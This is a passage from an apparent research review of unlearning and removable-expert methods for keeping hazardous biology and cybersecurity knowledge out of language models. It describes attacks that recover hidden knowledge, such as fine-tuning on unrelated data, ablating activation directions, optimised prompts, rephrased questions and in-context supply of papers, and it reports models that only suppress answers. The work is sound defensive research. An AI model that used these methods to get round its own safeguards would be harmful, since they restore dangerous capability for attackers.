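L_anchor = ‖g − a‖²,

where g is the list of weights from the router, and a contains 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. On the model Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU alone cut MMLU accuracy from 59.8% to 35.6%. With SEUF it fell only to 53.5%, and accuracy on WMDP was close to guessing in both cases. SEUF changed just 0.06% of the model's parameters.

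Changing only one expert, as SEUF does, may not be enough to remove the knowledge. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) forced unlearned models to use the experts that the original router would have chosen. This raised accuracy on WMDP from 26% to 37% for ordinary unlearning and from 25% to 33% for SEUF. Their method blocks router updates that would change which experts handle retain-set text, but lets every expert change. For models unlearned this way, the same forcing raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%.

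There is also disagreement about whether unlearning more experts does more harm. Zhuang and colleagues found that it did. At the same level of forgetting, MMLU accuracy was 51.0% after unlearning one expert and 25.7% after unlearning six in different layers. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes such damage to poor protection. Retain-set text protects an expert only when the router sends the text to that expert. If an expert handles 30% of forget tokens but 2% of retain tokens, forgetting acts on it 15 times as often as protection does.

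TRACE applies unlearning to every expert that forget-set text activates unusually often, and gives extra weight to the retain-set tokens routed to those experts. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it kept MMLU accuracy at 55.4%, compared with 45.5% for SEUF and 56.7% for the original model, and it forgot slightly more than SEUF. But SEUF, GRIP and TRACE all overwrite experts that stay in the model. The attacks in these studies also used prompts or forced routing rather than fine-tuning.

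### How REX works

REX, short for Relocating into Removable Experts, adds new experts to a finished model and later deletes them. Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in October 2026. They used the WMDP forget sets as target text and educational web pages as general text.

REX begins by copying the experts on which the target text depends most. For each expert it computes

Δ_i = f_i(target) − f_i(general),

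where f_i is the share of tokens for which the router picks expert *i*. An expert that handles 40% of biology tokens and 38% of general tokens gets only 0.02, while one that handles 15% and 1% gets 0.14. In every layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences. It then multiplies the weights of the eight originals by a number between 0.3 and 0.7, so that they compete less with their copies. Setting them to zero would have badly damaged the model's general ability.

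The model then trains with SGTM's masking rule, which lets target text update only the new experts and general text update only the original ones. Both kinds of text update the routers, and everything else stays frozen. The new experts are off when the model trains on general text.

Training often didn't write dangerous knowledge into the new experts, though the method sounds as if it would. In four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero. Those experts stayed near-copies of the originals, and training changed only the routers and the original experts.

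REX also steers the router with two additional losses. One of them acts on z, the share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

L_mass = λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z) on target text, and λ_s · max(0, z − τ_s) on general text.

For Qwen3.5, the floor τ_h is 0.75, the ceiling τ_s is 0.02, and the strengths λ_h and λ_s are 6 and 1. If the new experts get 60% of the weight on a batch of biology text, the penalty is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and it falls to zero at 75%. The other loss pushes the new experts' scores on general text below the cut-off for selection, so that the router does not select them there even after training ends. Across the three models tested, the new experts' share of the weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

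Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and runs a light round of RMU on the remaining experts in three early layers, to deal with knowledge that the deletion missed. The developer can keep a copy of the deleted experts and put them back for trusted users.

### What the deletion removed

Jin and colleagues applied REX to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Intern-S2, with separate runs for biosecurity and cybersecurity. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP.

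| State of the model | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| After training, new experts in place | 81.8% | 76.2% | 79.4% |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4% | 33.6% | 29.6% |
| Cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 71.0% | 61.9% |

The paper's main result for Qwen3.5 is that deleting the experts lowers the score from 80.8% to 32.4%. These figures come from the last two rows, where the rest of the model has gone through the clean-up. Before the clean-up, deleting the same experts lowered the score only from 81.8% to 62.9%. Much of the biology knowledge was therefore still in the weights that REX keeps, and RMU accounted for most of the further drop to 32.4%.

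The high score with the removable experts put back doesn't prove that they hold all the missing knowledge either. With them in place, biology text mostly bypasses the experts that RMU disrupted, so later layers may receive normal activations again and be able to use knowledge that the model never lost.

Deleting the new experts did have a specific effect, though. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its biology score, which averaged 78.9% over five attempts.

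It is less clear that REX's additions to SGTM's rule move more knowledge. With that rule alone, deletion lowered Intern-S2's biology score from 84.2% to 68.4%. With the full method, deletion lowered it from 79.4% to 64.3%. The drop was about the same in both cases, 15 to 16 points. The full method ended with a lower score because it had already made the model worse at biology before deletion.

In cybersecurity, the three models scored between 50.8% and 58.9% at the start and between 26.3% and 29.4% after deletion and clean-up. The later scores matched or came within a few points of the best of the nine unlearning methods the researchers ran for comparison.

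### Where the other losses fell

Removing biology lowered Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Most of the loss was in ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions. Accuracy in those subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy in all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. The pattern was similar for the other two models. Removing cybersecurity cut Qwen3.5's accuracy in four computer science subjects from 81.8% to 58.5%, but this had little effect on the overall score because those subjects make up only 3% of the questions.

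Jin and colleagues treat the loss in neighbouring subjects as a sign of real removal. When they ran the same RMU clean-up on Intern-S2 without REX, its accuracy in the biology and health subjects stayed at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% after both steps. They argue that RMU alone suppresses answers to the target questions, whereas deletion also removes the surrounding knowledge. They may be right, but losing 20 points in medicine and biology is also a serious drawback.

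Losses outside the neighbouring subjects were usually small. The main exception was Gemma 4, whose score on a school mathematics test fell from 71.4% to 53.6% when REX removed cybersecurity knowledge. Later fine-tuning brought the score back up to 69.9%.

### Fine-tuning with the experts attached

Developers normally fine-tune a model before they release it. To test REX under these conditions, Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with life-science material left out, and then deleted the experts again. They also fine-tuned the models produced by other unlearning methods on the same data.

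Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU. The share of the removal that survived is

share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning).

This gives (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4), or 80%, for REX and (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1), or 13%, for RMU. REX also had the lowest final score in all six experiments, excluding methods that had severely damaged the model's general ability.

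But the test differed between methods, because the REX models had their removable experts attached during fine-tuning and the others had nothing comparable. Someone who downloads the public version would not have those experts. The paper's ablation experiments include a test closer to that situation, in which the researchers deleted the experts, ran the clean-up and then fine-tuned what was left. The table gives biology scores after fine-tuning and, in brackets, the share of the removal that remained.

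| What the researchers fine-tuned | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX with experts attached, deleted afterwards | 42.8% (80%) | 41.3% (83%) | 55.0% (53%) |
| REX with experts already deleted | 63.0% (40%) | 55.7% (51%) | 64.6% (35%) |
| RMU alone | 78.3% (13%) | 60.8% (36%) | 82.0% (3%) |

REX still does better than RMU in the fairer comparison, but by much less. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the RMU clean-up (62.9% and 64.3%, respectively). It apparently undid the clean-up but not the effect of deleting the experts, which had lowered the score by about 20 points. In Gemma 4, where deletion alone had less effect, some of the clean-up's effect also survived fine-tuning.

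REX no longer wins every comparison under the same change of test. In cybersecurity, the three REX models scored about 36% when the researchers fine-tuned them without their experts. The Gemma 4 model scored 35.7%, the same as RMU and slightly worse than another unlearning method, which scored 35.5%.

According to Jin and colleagues, leaving the experts attached helps because the router sends them text related to the target, so removing them also removes what the model learned from that text. There may be another reason, since the instructions contained little or no biology. A model with its experts attached can already handle such instructions, so fine-tuning may do less to repair the weights that RMU disrupted.

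Keeping the experts attached helps a developer who wants to fine-tune once and serve two versions. After fine-tuning, the complete models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original models fine-tuned in the same way, so trusted users would lose fairly little. But a developer who needs only a public version could fine-tune first and apply RMU last, which would avoid the rebound measured here. For an open-weight model, the most important advantage is how well the removal lasts once other people can train it.

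Intern-S2 is the weakest case. Its biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the experts attached, so almost half of the removal disappeared. The complete version improved from 61.9% to 78.6% over the same fine-tuning. Because the instructions left out biology, fine-tuning probably restored access to knowledge that the clean-up had hidden, rather than teaching the model that much biology.

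None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on hazardous text, as a relearning test would. The comparison also left out methods built to withstand fine-tuning, such as TAR, and every stage of training used a single random seed. The evidence shows that REX resists ordinary fine-tuning better than standard unlearning does, but it is unknown how much work a determined attacker would need.

### Redirecting what the labels missed

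REX also depends on accurate labels. Unlike SGTM, it does not allow absorption, because it treats all text outside the forget set as general and switches off the new experts for that text. Any virology in the educational web pages can therefore train only the original experts and the routers.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) designed a method for finished models whose developer has found only some of the corrupted examples in the training data. They worked with image classifiers, where a corrupted example might be a picture with a wrong label or with a hidden trigger that makes the model give a particular answer. Retraining without the examples the developer has found isn't enough, because the ones that remain can teach the model the same mistake.

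REM first adds new, untrained neurons to the model. It then uses NPO to remove the effect of the known corrupted examples from the original neurons. This removal has to happen before any redirection, because a model that already stores the mistake would go on using the neurons that hold it. For a similar reason, REX weakens the experts it copies.

The method then trains on all the data, clean and corrupted, to repair the damage from NPO. Every image passes through all the original neurons and a small selection of the new ones. The known corrupted images share one selection, which comes to hold what they have in common, while each of the remaining images gets a random selection. NPO continues throughout the repair, keeping the known corruption out of the original neurons. At the end, the developer deletes the new neurons.

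Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on three kinds of corruption, varying the share of corrupted images identified from 10% to 100%. On average, a small classifier treated with REM labeled 81% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 65% after NPO alone and 54% after retraining without the known bad examples. After REM, accuracy on clean images was 90.5%, the same as after retraining. In one test with a hidden trigger, the researchers had identified only half of the affected images. The trigger worked on 99% of images containing it before REM and on about 10% afterwards, which is chance with ten possible labels.

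These results support the idea of letting a removable part of the model absorb unlabelled material, but they fall far short of showing that virology could be removed from a language model. The main experiments involved only 1,000 corrupted images, and each had a correct label that the model could return to. Knowledge of a science is much broader, and because it is accurate, ordinary text keeps reinforcing it.

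### New parts and old knowledge

A developer can also add removable parts without changing the original weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to adapters on frozen models of up to 32 billion parameters. The aim is to confine unwanted behaviour learned in later training to an adapter, so that deleting the adapter removes the behaviour. This method can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining, because the frozen weights still contain it.

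A developer who can pretrain the model can use gradient routing to confine knowledge to experts from the start. Manifund's *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, a funding proposal, describes an MoE model with 1.2 billion parameters that learned medicine mainly in designated experts. After deleting those experts, the researchers needed about 500 million tokens of medical text to restore the model's performance on US medical licensing exam questions. The models and tests are too different for a direct comparison with REX, but Qwen3.5 without its removable experts regained 60% of its lost biology score from half as many tokens, in a training mixture with the life sciences removed.

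## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

After an edit, an unlearning run or the deletion of a module, the developer has to check whether the target knowledge is gone from the weights or only missing from the model's answers. If a test recovers the knowledge without teaching it to the model, the knowledge was still there. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because someone who tries harder might succeed. The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

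| Test | What the tester needs | How a model can pass and still hold the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Questions with known answers | It fails only on questions in that format |
| Rephrased questions | Many prompts and a way to judge written answers | Nobody tried the prompt that works |
| Scoring the text of each answer | The model's probabilities | Text about the subject disrupts the model's processing |
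| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | The weights or a fine-tuning service | The developer trained it to withstand such fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on some removed facts, then testing others | The same, plus facts that nobody can infer from each other | It hides each fact separately |
| Inspecting the internals | The weights and, ideally, the original model | The inspection looks for the wrong mechanism |

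A high benchmark score is more informative than a low one, because a model that still answers the questions correctly has not lost the knowledge. A score near 25% on WMDP shows only that the model does no better than guessing on those four-option questions, and it may still have the knowledge.

### Asking in other ways

The simplest variation is to ask the same question again. A deployed model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, while many tests take the most probable token every time. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that knowledge that seems gone when tested this way reliably resurfaces under random sampling. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing a fact, the chance that at least one of *k* answers contains it is 1 − 0.95^k, or 92% for 50 answers, though the attacker still has to recognise the right one.

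Rewording the question can reveal more. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors and compared six ways of making it forget some of them. Two methods only added material to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged, and worked badly once the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors. The researchers therefore attacked only the other four: RMU, NPO and two methods related to NPO, SimNPO and AltPO.

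The attacks covered only two authors, with 20 questions about each. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play or an encyclopedia entry to complete, and rewrote those that failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget Quality | Leaks, average of eight styles | Leaks, multiple choice | Leaks, text completion |
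|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

Forget Quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten authors resembles that of a model trained without them, and 1 is the best score. SimNPO's score was almost perfect, yet three-quarters of the attacks on it produced leaks. Even prompts that simply asked the question and requested a full factual answer succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time.

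Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes the result as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery. The size of that gap is uncertain because the judge made mistakes. It was right about seven of the ten answers that one of the researchers checked by hand. It gave a score of 0.739 to an answer that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

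A model that had never seen the biographies would also invent plausible parents, and the judge would count some of them as leaks. Gupta and colleagues report no leakage rate for such a model, so the figures have an upper baseline (87.5%) but no lower one. If that rate were 30%, NPO would have left (72.8 − 30) / (87.5 − 30), or 74%, of the measurable knowledge in place. If it were 60%, NPO would have left 47%.

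Some of the leaks were real, though. The AltPO model's output correctly gave the Prix Goncourt as one author's award, in almost the exact words of the reference answer, which would be very unlikely by guessing. The SimNPO model's output correctly gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, but this example is less convincing because the surname makes that answer easy to guess.

The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. However, they measured these leaks by word overlap instead of using the judge, and they give no figure for the model before unlearning. A model that learned the biographies in English might have done badly in Japanese even before unlearning.

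### Scoring the answer instead of the letter

To pass a multiple-choice test, a model has to retrieve the answer and give the matching letter. Unlearning can disrupt only the matching. Such a model might give A, B, C and D equal probabilities when asked where the Space Needle is, yet give the word "Seattle" a much higher probability than "Denver" when the question has no lettered options.

In the second part of their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap ran this check on 23 public models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. Some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. But 14 of the 23 still gave the right answer's text the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. These figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*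 (2026).

Guessing is unlikely to explain this. The cloze test in *Deep Ignorance* scored answers in a similar way, and the filtered models did little better than chance. The comparison is imperfect because that test covered a different subject, and because the questions a model used to get right include some it could guess. A model trained without the cybersecurity text would give a better baseline.

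The other nine models may have kept the knowledge. Scoring the text avoids the problem of naming a letter, but the model still has to process a question about the forbidden subject, and unlearning may have disrupted that too.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Nobody can try every prompt, so testers also look for evidence that doesn't depend on finding the right one. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites a suggestion by Che and colleagues that fine-tuning attacks tend to recover at least as much knowledge as adversarial prompts. If the fine-tuning data are unrelated to the target knowledge, they can't have taught the model the answers it recovers.

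*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used this test to compare unlearning with refusal training. It started from three versions of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters: one that had gone through RMU, one through NPO, and one through refusal training on the same hazardous topics. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.4%.

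| State of the model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| One direction removed from each block's activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| A small set of weights deleted | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

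Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to refusal training and 66% of that lost to NPO. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples restored all of it for all three methods. Using only ten lowered MMLU accuracy by less than two points.

The RMU model recovered more than the model trained only to refuse under each of these attacks. General damage may account for part of the difference, since RMU had lowered the model's MMLU score by one point, while NPO and refusal training had lowered it by six and eight. But the experiment does not support the idea that RMU protects better than refusal training once an attacker has the weights.

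The last three rows are useful evidence because none of those changes could add knowledge. Removing a direction only subtracts from the activations. If the direction is (1, 0), for example, activations of (5, 2) become (0, 2). For RMU, this was enough to restore the original score.

A restored score doesn't mean an attacker would get useful help. With the optimised text in front of the question, the RMU model could discuss the WMDP questions again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The test measures whether the knowledge survives, and a developer needs other evaluations to measure how dangerous that knowledge is in practice.

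A model that has really lost the knowledge should not regain it from unrelated text. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed this test when the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia, while the REX models regained part of their biology score from ordinary instructions. Passing is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone when a method such as TAR has trained the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, because the model may only have learned to withstand them.

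### Facts that nobody can guess

Fine-tuning the model on the target subject is a stronger attack, but if the model then answers questions about it, the model may have either recovered old knowledge or learned the subject again.

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another. One of their datasets pairs invented names with random birth years, so knowing Aidan Li's birth year doesn't help anyone guess Alla Nelles's. Suppose a model has unlearned five of these birth years, and an attacker retrains it on four. If one mechanism was hiding all five, retraining weakens it and the fifth comes back. If the fifth is no longer in the weights, retraining on the other four can't recover it.

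Their definition of removal follows the same logic. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so the retraining test serves as an estimate.

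Besides the birthdays, Deeb and Roger used the dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a reduced version of WMDP. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They applied three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers), mostly to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The main results cover models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

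The 88% figure is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining / original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

Also retraining the original model corrects for any improvement from practising the question format. But the recovery rate also counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80%, a model that has lost all the knowledge will still get 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of 70.4%, or 83% of the original's lead over guessing. This is still most of the knowledge, and 88% was the lowest rate for any of the three datasets the model had learned in pretraining.

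Stronger unlearning didn't remove the facts. Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, which left the model nearly useless, but retraining still recovered most of the event dates.

They checked the test on a model that had never seen the birthdays and on one that was certain to retain them after unlearning. The first reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays after retraining on the others, so retraining itself teaches very little about them. For the second, they trained only the earlier layers on the birthdays, until the model scored 98%, and then applied unlearning only to the later layers. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

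The results for birthdays learned in a recent round of fine-tuning differed from those for pretraining knowledge. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model without the knowledge would have about the same recovery rate, so these two methods may really have removed the birthdays. Tests on recently taught facts, as in TOFU, can therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on virology learned in pretraining.

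The birthday data also show that a small flaw in a dataset can change the outcome. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten information. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates because of a reviewer's question, and most of that recovery disappeared for the two methods.

The test's main limitation is that it needs independent facts. To get them from WMDP, Deeb and Roger removed questions that tested skills or overlapped with others, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. The test can't be applied to an ability such as programming, because practice on some tasks helps with the rest. For an ability or a whole field, the best available comparison is with a data-filtered model retrained in the same way, which is how the SGTM and GRAM researchers tested durability. The published experiments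 on SGTM, GRAM and REX did not include held-out facts.

Deeb and Roger also warn that the test could miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model. This matters for CIR, the unlearning method that removes whatever its updates for different facts have in common. CIR's good result on this test could mean that the facts are gone or that each is hidden separately, because in either case retraining on some of them would do little to bring back the others.

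### Inspecting the internals

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original to see how unlearning had lowered the scores. 新智元 describes two ways the models appeared to hide the knowledge.

In some models, cybersecurity text acted as a trigger that disrupted the internal computation, so the answer never formed properly. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test worked this way. This behavior resembles the backdoor effect in RMU.

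Other models, trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, computed the answer partway through their layers and then suppressed it near the output. In these models, neurons that respond to all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to several hundred times as active with TAR. TAR withstood many of the fine-tuning attacks in its own evaluation, so resistance to fine-tuning does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

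The researchers then tested these explanations by intervening on the models' activations. In models unlearned with the methods K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer's text ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before this change, the unlearning would have looked fairly successful even to testers who scored the text of the answers.

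In several other models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. This is slightly weaker evidence than removing a direction, because it restores a small part of the original model. But the first part of the study found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, so a few dozen could hardly have brought back the answers by themselves.

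Inspection is much less convincing when it finds nothing. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the models' intermediate layers with the logit lens, which treats each layer's activations as if they were the final ones. On the RMU model, this reached only 31.8% accuracy, not far above guessing. But the knowledge was still in the weights, since ten harmless examples restored nearly all of it. If unlearning disrupts the early layers, the answer may never appear in the activations, and a tool that reads activations will miss it.

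### Damage and other false passes

A ruined model can pass nearly all of these tests. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, reports an example from researchers at Hefei University of Technology, who applied an existing unlearning method to a model that processes both images and text. When they asked it which city a certain person lived in, it only repeated a single word. It gave the same word when they showed it a photograph and asked about the person's hair colour. This model would have scored excellently on a test that counted only the private facts it revealed.

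The researchers therefore graded coherence separately and asked about people the model should forget, people it should remember, and details visible in the photographs. Equivalent tests for a model that is supposed to have lost virology would cover virology, neighbouring subjects such as cell biology, and the ability to answer from a text that the user supplies.

MMLU alone can't detect all of the damage. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and Fleming, 2025) looked for losses that standard benchmarks miss. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the test questions, although the original model could answer them. Testers should therefore read some of the model's written answers, especially to harmless questions close to the target.

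In a relearning test, damage to the model can also make forgetting look more durable than it is, so the SGTM researchers repeated their test on models with equal general ability. Another control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen parameters, to check that the effect comes from the particular parameters removed. The REX researchers did this with experts.

A poorly tuned attack can also cause a false pass. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates in their main tests and kept the best result. They searched more widely when they tested RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful material. The best settings recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. Many others failed, and a developer who had tried only one of those would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

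## Deploying a model with removable knowledge

Some attackers can still get what they want from a model even if its developer completely removes dangerous knowledge from its weights. The table compares five safeguards, each used alone, by what an attacker can do. The ratings are rough because they draw on different models and tests.

| Safeguard | Attacker only sends prompts | Attacker supplies dangerous material, in the prompt or through search | Attacker uses the company's fine-tuning service | Attacker holds the weights |
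|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Output filter | Good | Good, if it also reads the material | Fair | None |
| Data filtering | Good | None | Good | Fair |
| Unlearning | Fair | Depends on the method | Weak | Weak |
| Removable modules | Probably good | Probably none | Good against small attacks | Fair if deleted, none if only switched off |

### The reasons for the ratings

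Someone who can only send prompts will often get past refusal training, because jailbreaks can reach knowledge that is still in the model. Output filters did much better in large red-teaming exercises, although experts still found ways through. With data filtering, a jailbreak can recover little beyond what the filter missed and what the model can infer. Removing a module should protect about as well, since GRAM came close to matching data filtering on removed subjects. That evidence is indirect because the GRAM models were never trained to hold a conversation. Unlearning gets a lower rating because its results conflict. An automated search for jailbreaks failed against RMU, but reworded questions drew answers from models that had supposedly forgotten a set of biographies.

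An attacker who supplies the dangerous material needs the model only to explain or apply it. Filtering the training data or removing a module can't prevent this, because both affect only what the weights contain. Refusal training still applies, but jailbreaks can still defeat it. An output filter can still catch the material if the company also runs it on uploaded documents and search results. Some unlearning methods also help, because they disrupt the model whenever it processes the subject.

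A company that offers a fine-tuning service keeps the weights and can inspect the data customers upload. It can also run its output filter on the customised model, though a customer might train the model to disguise its answers. Refusal training and unlearning are weak protections because fine-tuning on harmless data can undo them. If the knowledge was never in the weights, the customer has to upload it, which takes more text than undoing those protections and is easier to notice.

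Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the output filter, train away its refusals and usually reverse unlearning with little compute. Data filtering holds up longer, but enough fine-tuning on the missing subject overcomes it. A model with the module deleted resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data, though only against a small attack. Switching the module off without deleting it gives no protection, because the attacker can switch it back on.

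### Putting the knowledge back

The column for supplied material contains the main objection to removal. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, base it on in-context learning, a language model's ability to perform a task from a description in its prompt. Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and *x* a request that depends on the removed knowledge. The attacker looks for a prompt such that

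M̂(prompt + *x*) ≈ M(*x*).

A better removal algorithm can't solve this problem, because even a model that never saw the forget set can learn from its prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this with the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstracts. This is the easiest version of the task, since the passage contains the answer. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a working procedure or recognise a mistake in one of them.

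A method called circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts. It trains LoRA adapters at several layers to leave activations on harmless text unchanged and rotate activations on dangerous text until they are at right angles to their original direction. Suppose a sentence about a virus originally produces activations of (3, 4), and a later layer multiplies them by weights of (3, 4) and adds the results, which gives 9 + 16 = 25. If training changes the activations to (4, −3), the same calculation gives 12 − 12 = 0, so the later layer gets no signal even though the sentence is in the prompt.

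Suppression has an advantage over removal here, because a model that can't process a subject can't read about it either. But fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly reverses circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by combining it with data filtering. The combination also resisted prompts that included 16 example questions with answers, which filtering alone handled less well. None of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on the dangerous subject and gave it the abstracts.

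The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the model false information. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the forget set with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

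### Working out the missing facts

A model may also use what it still knows to infer what the developer removed. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. Suppose a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is anything big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can still describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about one using the concepts it still has. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would then no longer understand zebras.

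Their other example is a model that has lost the concept of a bomb but still knows chemistry. If a user describes a substance with the right properties under another name, a model that reasons well enough might derive a recipe. High-school chemistry has to stay in the model for other reasons, so the developer can't remove that too.

The paper presents an argument but no experiments, and the argument's importance probably depends on the subject. A model that understands programming well may find a software flaw that no text has ever described. Much of virology, by contrast, consists of results from particular experiments. One sample question from WMDP asks which mutations researchers observed in a study of flu transmission between mammals, and a model can't work out the answer from general biology. Removal should therefore work better for such facts than for the skill of finding software flaws.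 More capable models will probably infer more in both subjects.

The main removal experiments provide little evidence about this. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, like the GRAM models, weren't trained to follow instructions, so researchers couldn't ask them to reason at length about a gap in their knowledge. A developer could test a finished model by asking it questions that experts can answer but whose answers aren't in the training data, and giving it plenty of time to reason but no search tool.

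### Removal as one layer

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering training data should be one of several defences. Removing knowledge and filtering outputs complement each other because they cover different routes to the same knowledge. If the model knows the virology, an attacker needs only a question and an answer that both pass the filter. If it doesn't, the attacker may also have to supply a paper or have the model search for one, which gives the filter more to detect. How much this helps in practice is unknown.

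Shumailov and colleagues likewise argue that even perfect unlearning needs content filtering alongside it, but they don't expect filtering to catch everything. Whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a dangerous request into parts that each look innocent. An attacker may also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. A model without the knowledge is less likely to reveal this, because it can't reliably distinguish recipes that would work from those that wouldn't.

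O'Brien and colleagues suggest another reason to worry less about search. If dangerous information is easy to find, a person could use the search tool directly, so the model adds little. This is reasonable when the person needs a single fact, but much less so when the model is an agent, which uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. An agent can find forty papers, pick out the relevant paragraphs and compare them. A novice with the same search engine may be unable to do this. Much of the text that a developer filters out of the training data is still on the web, where the agent can find it.

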